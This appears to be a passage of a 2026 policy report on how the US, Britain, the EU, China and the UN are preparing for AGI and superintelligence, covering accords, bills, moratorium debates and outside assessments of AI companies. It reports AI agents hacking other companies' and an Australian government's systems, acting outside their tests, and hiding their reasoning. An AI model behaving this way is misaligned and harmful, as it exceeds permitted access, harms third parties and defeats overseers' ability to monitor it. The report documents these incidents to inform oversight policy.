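The confusion also affects policy statements. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that Trump wanted America to "stay the leaders in superintelligence", as quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Clayton may have meant that American companies should keep selling the best models, or that they should be the first to build something smarter than everyone alive. It is unclear from the quotation which he meant, though the second would be one of the most consequential goals a government has ever adopted.

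The damage is limited because agencies can still write "artificial general intelligence", which the order does not mention and section 1535 keeps in law. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the technology's advanced capabilities. A definition that reserved the name for the strongest systems could restore some of the lost distinction. The proposal was due to the president by 28 November, but nobody has to publish it.

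On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office, whose head sits on the section 1535 committee, the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programmes continue unchanged, as do the rules for security, privacy and responsible use, according to Marine Corps guidance. Later that month Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

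### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page document there, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

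The signatories promised four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities, poor alignment, and hacking or entering computer systems in ways nobody intended. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor would check it again. An independent committee of the board would receive both sets of findings and make sure the problems get fixed.

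The promise about unintended hacking came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. That promise is the closest the administration has come to addressing loss of control with the companies concerned. But the Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

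The Accord also lets the companies decide how strict the checks will be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A company would keep its word whether its auditor spent six months trying to make its models misbehave or only read its paperwork.

Officials have since added dates to these commitments. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but missing them breaks no law.

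### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's main attempt to decide what the government itself should do is the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force Trump announced on 4 October. It is led by Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Its other members include the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and Sacks (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government is responsible for.

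*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold counts the 120 days from that date, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027. The members also agreed there to commission a study from the president's council of science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could include what happens when people can no longer direct or stop a system, though the advisers could also treat it as record-keeping.

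The task force has a wider job than the study. According to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal account, it will review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, look for gaps in existing law, and develop responses to threats from advanced AI. If the members produce those responses, the United States would have the beginnings of a plan. But their work is constrained by the administration's wish to avoid rules that would hold companies back.

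A separate Justice Department group, announced on 5 November, will be the department's link to the task force. It deals mainly with prosecuting crimes that involve AI and protecting American technology from misuse, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### Two bills in Congress

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers of advanced AI systems to submit them for government testing before release. The tests would cover loss of control and use in weapons, and the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, would use the results to propose ways of regulating AI and superintelligence, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

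The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and a company that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's page on the act (2025) lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the sponsors launched the bill while the White House was warning that regulation could hurt America in its competition with China.

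Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, went much further a year later. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found, and the United States would seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building one.

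Sanders and Casar's bill also defines superintelligence too broadly, as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system that only matches people is AGI by most definitions, so the bill would ban AGI as well. Some existing models might qualify, depending on how broad a range a court required and which humans it chose for comparison. The sponsors also want to prohibit "precursor" abilities, including deceiving humans and helping to design weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

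Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause in the United States without such an agreement. In the House, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler proposed a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported.

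The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections should make hearings on AI easier to arrange. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The main obstacle to a binding law is still Trump's veto. He remains president until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Sanders and Casar have little chance of winning that many votes. Mandatory testing has better prospects because it has a Republican sponsor in Hawley, and supporters could attach it to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and which previously included section 1535.

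### Companies and their employees ask for limits

Some of the pressure for stronger rules comes from within the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could develop such tools before deciding whether to use them.

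In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for an AI slowdown, and on 30 November he outlined a law that would impose one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees, and the government could block models it considered unsafe. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

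The waiting period is meant to slow an intelligence explosion by setting a minimum length for each cycle of improvement, however good the machines became at research. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Casar replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed instead that the leading companies agree to a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested setting the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.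 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Without a measure that companies trust, none of them could show that a rival had crossed a limit.

The administration has shown little interest in binding limits. Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies want rules that suit them and burden their competitors. The charge is plausible for some of the plan, since a company as rich as Anthropic can afford embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up can. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would most burden whichever company had the strongest model. A company can also have selfish reasons for describing a real danger, so Sacks's reply does not settle whether the government needs the powers Amodei described.

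### Where the steps fall on the five levels

| Step | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Equip, in part | Recommends testing and research on control, but takes no position on AGI |
| Section 1535, December 2025 | Assess and plan, on paper | Requires a forecast and a policy for AGI, without staff or money |
| June 2026 order | Equip, narrowly | Gives security agencies a way to test models, for hacking ability only |
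| Renaming order, September 2026 | None | Praises AI's power without stating that machines may surpass people |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | Companies make promises, and the government binds nobody |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Assess | Is studying risks, and may propose responses in 2027 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal and Sanders-Casar bills | Decide, if passed | Would impose duties and penalties, but neither is law |

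The gap in the middle of the scale could narrow soon. The Pentagon committee's report is due at the end of January 2027, and the task force's review is due in mid-February. Only the committee is legally required to address AGI by name.

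## What have Britain, Europe, China and the United Nations done since 2025?

American companies build most of the leading AI models, so other governments have less power over them than the US government does. Still, some foreign leaders have spoken more plainly about the danger. In November 2026 Britain's prime minister warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. China's president has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, and the UN Secretary-General wants countries to agree by late 2027 on how to manage the risks. Of the four, only the European Union has a law that requires developers of frontier models to reduce such risks.

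### A moratorium in the House of Lords

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a pledge repeated in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In March 2025 a government spokesperson said ministers were still committed to a law and would consult the public "in due course", according to The Independent's *Government urged to bring forward AI regulations which put ‘humans at heart’*. By January 2026 ministers had published neither a bill nor a consultation. Members of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, questioned them about advanced AI three times in four weeks.

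On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, cited a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems might evade human control. According to Parliament's official record, Hansard (2026), Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, stop anyone developing it in Britain and champion an international ban. Lord Leong, replying for the government, agreed to none of this but said the government was preparing for "the possibility of rapid AI progress". The measures he described for keeping AI controllable were testing by the AI Security Institute and up to £15 million for research.

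Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. A short debate followed, without a vote. Hansard (2026) records him arguing that each AI company was speeding up because its competitors were, so he wanted governments to act together. He pointed out that countries had agreed a major nuclear treaty during the Cold War and later banned chemical weapons. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, added the example of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer.

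These precedents show that rivals can sign treaties in bad times, but the signatories gave up less than a treaty on machines smarter than humans would require. Industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, whereas nobody has a substitute for a machine that might make the country that owns it the richest and strongest on earth.

Clement-Jones also attacked the government's policy of regulating AI mainly where people use it, so that the medicines regulator deals with AI in healthcare and the financial regulator with AI in banks. He argued that if a system surpassed people in every field, regulators could not control it sector by sector, and the law would have to apply to the companies developing it.

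Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits as an independent, had talked with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and thought that a moratorium "would be unenforceable". Lord Markham, a Conservative, was also doubtful. He said North Korea had built nuclear weapons even though they require enrichment plants that other countries can see. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium might let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop it first.

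But Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, and Markham's argument works best against Britain stopping alone. It also understates how hard superintelligence would be to build. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, whose electricity use is hard to hide, and specialised chips that al-Qaeda could not make. Markham's argument gets stronger with time, however. Negele and colleagues report that developers need about half as much computing power every eight months to reach the same performance. At that rate, a model that once needed 64 data centres would need one after four years. Inspectors who looked for large data centres might therefore enforce a moratorium for some years, but not indefinitely.

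Baroness Neville-Jones, another Conservative, thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term because President Trump would not agree to one. This was arguably the most serious objection, because most of the companies Hunt wanted to restrain are American.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not say whether the government would propose a moratorium. She would not "speculate on any further legislation", and ended by arguing that Britain's resilience depended on being competitive in AI. On 3 February, Leong told peers that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and promised that the government would "legislate where necessary" (Hansard, 2026). When Tarassenko asked for an expert commission on the approach of superintelligence, Leong answered by describing the institute's tests for deception and for models that copy themselves.

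Ministers had committed to testing, research and keeping Parliament informed, but not to a moratorium, a date for a law or an inquiry like the Warnock committee, which shaped Britain's rules on embryo research. If 2030 was a serious possibility, they had about four years left and had gone a year and a half without starting the consultation they promised.

### Britain changes its tone

In September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins by their AI agents, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group that had also helped Hunt and Fairfax, drafted the bill.

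According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. By defining it through the threat to the state, Sobel avoids the argument over which humans a machine must beat, which causes trouble for the Sanders-Casar bill in Congress. But officials might not learn that a system could neutralise them until somebody had built it. The bill's restrictions on "precursors" are meant to address this problem.

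Private members' bills rarely become law. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Sobel's bill was unlikely to get far beyond its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, unless the government supported it. The government had also rejected a "kill switch" for turning off an AI model in an emergency.

British ministers changed how they talked about AI faster than they changed the law. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whose post had just been raised to Cabinet level, said that the world was crossing the threshold into "the age of superintelligence". He thought a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable". LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that the White House had banned British access to the latest models from American companies, then reversed the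 ban after Narayan lobbied against it. Britain's ability to test frontier AI therefore depended on the White House's willingness to allow access.

On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had become Britain's prime minister in July, told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He based this on a letter from the AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

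Burnham announced £500 million in new money and a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the money will pay for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Most of it could go on ordinary computer security. The government will also pass a cybersecurity bill that requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would help Britain survive an attack by an AI system, but it is not the promised law on the companies that develop AI.

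Burnham's larger plan is a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. He wants it to be signed by members of the G20 group of major economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. He admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

### Europe's missing plan

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen acknowledged AGI in unusually direct terms in 2025, telling a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". Negele and colleagues quote her remark at the start of their RAND Europe study, which examines whether AGI could come soon and whether Europe is ready for it.

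They began with forecasts. In 2020 users of the forecasting site Metaculus thought AGI was about 50 years away, but by late 2024 they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave median estimates of about 25% by the early 2030s and 50% by the 2040s. That same year, the research group Epoch AI combined several formal models and found only an 8% chance by 2030, and 27% by 2050, of AI that would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

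Negele and colleagues then looked for anything that might stop progress before AGI. The computing power used to train frontier models had been growing about fivefold a year, and better algorithms roughly tripled what the same hardware could do, so effective computing power grew about 15-fold a year. Developers were running short of good human writing to train on, but models had begun to learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers software could check. Electricity looked like the tightest constraint. AI data centres might need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total capacity. Even so, Negele and colleagues thought power shortages were unlikely to halt growth in the near future, and found no single bottleneck that made AGI implausible.

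Negele and colleagues' estimate that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, still depends heavily on judgement. The absence of an obvious barrier does not show that AGI will arrive, and Epoch's combination of formal models put the median date in the 2080s. Events since the study have favoured the shorter timelines. The study projected that by 2031 AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time. By November 2026, METR estimated that AI could do this for tasks of about a working week. At the study's doubling time of seven months, that length would reach a working month around the start of 2028. The study was reissued in May 2026 with its content unchanged, so its evidence still ends in November 2025.

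They found that European governments differ greatly in "strategic awareness", their ability to follow frontier AI and work out its consequences. They estimate that Britain has at least 300 officials working on AI policy and related analysis. The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks, but it cannot work on defence or national security, and its rigid pay scales slow its hiring. France's institute can work on national security but is a consortium of existing bodies, which critics fear will compete with one another. Germany had no equivalent institute, and its experts were scattered across ministries and agencies, so a chancellor who wanted to know what a new model meant for jobs, the army and the power grid would have had to ask several offices.

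The study recommends that the Commission's president order an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on Mario Draghi's influential 2024 report on European competitiveness. Someone with high political standing and technical credibility would lead the work and ideally finish it within six months. The report would cover how Europe can gain from AGI without losing its independence, how to prepare its institutions and societies, and how to help keep the world stable. National leaders would then discuss it at a dedicated meeting of the European Council.

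Negele and colleagues argue that the EU needs another report, on preparedness for AGI, even though this may seem a weak response to something that could arrive within four years. Europe could otherwise waste billions on computing centres it does not need, or find itself without access to systems on which its economy depends. They also think the decisions are too closely connected to leave to separate departments. The report would move the EU towards assessing and planning for AGI, but the member states would still have to act on it, especially in defence.

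### What does China want?

In 2017, China's central government, the State Council, published a national plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. According to Negele and colleagues, the government's economic goals are a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of value created in other industries. Factories, hospitals and phone makers could produce much of that value with AI far below human level, so these goals do not show that China is pursuing AGI.

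The best evidence that China's leaders have considered AGI comes from April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. Negele and colleagues treat this as a discussion of AGI at the highest political level. But the phrase, translated as "artificial general intelligence", can also mean general-purpose AI, a category that includes ChatGPT, so the Politburo may not have meant AGI.

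China's later policy has concentrated on getting people to use AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Meeting these targets would not require machines smarter than humans.

People who believe China is racing towards AGI can point out that several of its leading AI companies name AGI as their goal. The state also supports domestic chipmakers, funds research at its own laboratories and builds large data centres. Sceptics reply that official rhetoric is mostly about economic benefits. They worry that Americans who insist there is a race will start one, because each side will speed up for fear of the other.

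China's chip purchases fit either view. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). A government desperate to reach AGI first would probably buy every good chip it could get, while one that expected a long contest might refuse them to keep customers for its own chipmakers.

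On balance, the Chinese state seems to be aiming mainly for wide use of AI, while some Chinese companies seem to be aiming for AGI. This should reassure other governments only a little, because a company could reach AGI while officials were concentrating on using AI in factories, and data centres built to serve millions of users can also train new models.

Chinese officials treat loss of control as a risk. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, made preventing it one of its guiding principles. A year later, Xi Jinping said at the White House that China and the United States had a responsibility to ensure that AI development is "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The phrase does not commit China to slowing down or specify which humans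 should be in control, so a Communist Party official and an American senator could both endorse it while wanting very different things.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The United States and China began their latest round of talks on AI during the UN General Assembly in New York. On 21 September 2026 Bessent announced that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up a US-China AI Dialogue. He said the United States had also proposed a way for each country to notify the other, but gave no details. Three days later, before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

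When the summit ended on 26 September, the American and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and they scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" with China because America was far ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

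Trump's remarks do not contradict the written agreement, since an incident channel does not slow either country's AI development, but they do make the agreement less useful. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai and began shutting down American hospitals. Chinese officials could use the channel to say it was an accident. The Americans would have to decide whether to believe them, which would be much harder if neither side had ever shown the other how its systems behave. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

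Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said more generally that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI remains under human control.

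Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower but more formal commitment. After they met in Peru, the White House published a statement saying that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's official summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but its terms are much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves a list of 300 targets in 20 seconds is "involved" in the decision, even if an AI system chose every target. It is also unclear whether a drone attack on one ship is a "major" operation. Without a text, either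 government could violate the agreement as the other understands it while believing that it had complied.

### The Paris Call and the UN's request

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, including the leaders of Britain, Canada and Japan, Bessent, and the heads of several AI companies. The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, which will cover loss of control, and a public collection of results that are safe to release. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts examine their systems and to build in ways of interrupting them. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale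 harm.

These promises are far more specific than the public statements from the US-China talks. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement sets no timetable or penalties, and The Next Web reported that neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This condition would give the Paris Call some force, but governments would first have to write it into law.

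Macron was speaking by video to a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, hosted by the UN and Barbados. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on member states there "to develop within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The call he issued at the end of the summit was softer, asking governments to "begin discussions" on a framework rather than to develop one.

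Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The UN can help governments agree on what to measure, but it cannot impose a framework on unwilling members or inspect a laboratory without permission. It now has an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular forum where countries discuss AI governance.

### How the four compare

| Level | Britain | European Union | China | United Nations |
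|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Burnham warns of AI that improves itself | Von der Leyen expected near-human reasoning by 2026 | Xi calls for human control, but official wording on AGI is ambiguous | Guterres cites developers' warnings of existential risk |
| Assess | AI Security Institute briefs the prime minister | AI Office studies risks, but not defence | Official safety framework covers loss of control | Scientific panel on AI |
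| Plan | New Cabinet committee | RAND Europe has proposed a preparedness report | Targets for wide use of AI | Guterres has asked for a framework |
| Equip | Money and experts for testing | Legal powers, with a small budget | Chips, state laboratories and data centres | Centres that build countries' expertise |
| Decide | No law on frontier developers | AI Act | Binding rules for public chatbots, not for AGI | Cannot bind companies |

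British officials understand frontier models better than their European Union counterparts do, but they need a company's consent to test one. The EU's AI Office can demand information from companies but has fewer people to make sense of it. China's position is the hardest to judge from outside, because its leaders publish little about their internal discussions and its spending on computing could serve almost any goal.

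### What can a country without frontier laboratories prepare?

Most governments will never be able to order a frontier training run to stop, because nobody will carry one out on their territory, but the resulting AI systems can still harm them. LBC reports that in 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website and accessed private data.

Marovia, the invented country, has no important AI company, but it could start by hiring a few people who understand frontier models. Negele and colleagues think European governments lack such people more because of weak political will than because of a shortage of talent. Even a small team could tell ministers when a new model matters. It would not have to repeat others' tests, since Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute coordinates a testing network that includes Kenya and Singapore.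 The team could focus on what foreigners are unlikely to check, such as whether a model that refuses to plan a cyberattack in English also refuses in Marovian.

Guterres made a similar case in Bridgetown. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he wanted countries to share lessons from serious incidents and get better at testing AI in local conditions. He has proposed a global fund to help pay for this. The UN already supports a network of 27 centres of excellence across five regions.

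Marovia should also find out what would stop working if a foreign supplier withdrew its models overnight. Britain, a close American ally with its own testing institute, temporarily lost access to the newest models. In the Lords debate of 8 January, Baroness Kidron warned that Britain could not credibly switch suppliers in many critical services. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations needs a second supplier or staff who can still schedule them by hand. Marovia could require essential services to report attacks within a day, as Britain plans to, and decide in advance which official may disconnect government systems from a rogue AI agent.

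These precautions would be worth having even if AGI never arrived, because they also protect against ordinary hackers and suppliers going bankrupt. They would not give Marovia any say over how AGI is built; for that, it would need something other countries want. Singapore has gained influence by bringing researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety, while the United Arab Emirates has invested heavily in American data centres.

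A few countries have more leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could in theory slow AI development everywhere. Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could use this power freely, because it depends on the United States for security. Before threatening to withhold the machines, Dutch ministers would need to agree with their allies on what would justify it.

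## How far does preparation lag behind the technology?

No single number can show how far governments have fallen behind AI, because preparation and technology are measured in different units. METR measures AI's abilities in hours of human work, while government preparation involves staff, budgets, laws that take years to pass, and emergencies that may leave only minutes to respond. It is also unclear what would count as catching up. A government doesn't have to double its AI budget whenever the models improve, just as a fire brigade doesn't have to grow as fast as its city if it can still reach every house in time.

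An average score for preparedness would also mislead. If a country had an excellent law on frontier AI but nobody who could tell when a company was breaking it, the country might score 50% overall even though the law would protect no one. It makes more sense to assess separately what governments know, who works for them, what they can order companies to do, whether they have emergency plans, and how long all of this takes.

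### What governments can find out

AI companies know far more about frontier AI than governments do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that policymakers struggle to gauge how fast AI is progressing because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. ETV Bharat reported his statement in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

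The most thorough outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. Much of their evidence came from an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

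Employees using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which is hard to reconcile with progress that is only twice as fast. They may have overestimated the benefit, or AI may have sped up tasks that were not limiting the pace of research. METR found these reports difficult to interpret. It also warned that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. However, some growth rates had recently risen again, so the estimate could be too low.

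Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to thezvi, the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said it had seen no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but readers cannot see what it examined. METR also said the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

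Anthropic's public statements had not filled the gap. In an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement may have been true, but an official who read only that version would not have known how close the speedup was to a factor of two.

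METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a weak staff survey.

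Even Parliament has not been able to see the full evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment. The company's head for Britain and Ireland refused on 4 December (White, 2026). She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, but said the missing material could help other developers go faster. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

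Anthropic's argument for keeping the material from the public is reasonable. If the evidence shows which techniques speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was studying. The argument is much weaker as a reason to refuse Byrne's second request. Medicines regulators routinely read drug companies' unpublished trial data and manufacturing secrets without stopping those companies from competing.

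Governments were also slow to learn about the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents under test at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute acted on real computer systems outside their tests, in some cases by hacking them. The institute's incident happened in July, but the institute and Anthropic did not publish their investigations until October. By then Anthropic had finished training at least one internal model that was more powerful, going by the dates in The Indian Express. On 30 September, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about OpenAI's incident, according to METR's *Updates*.

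Some information has reached officials only through the press. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers. Without those sources, legislators would have had no obvious way to find out.

### Who works for the government

The US government's testing centre, the former AI Safety Institute, receives about $10 million a year. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at around $80 million, roughly eight times as much. The British institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, a modest sum in this field, the American centre could afford 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

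OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The American centre's entire annual budget would cover the AI used by about 17 such researchers. In six months, METR raised commitments of around $71 million, enough to fund the centre for about seven years.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the shortage, because a testing institute doesn't have to build a frontier model. A few specialists who can see a company's internal data may learn more than a hundred who can only query a finished model. Access therefore matters as much as money, and in Britain and the United States it still depends largely on the companies' consent.

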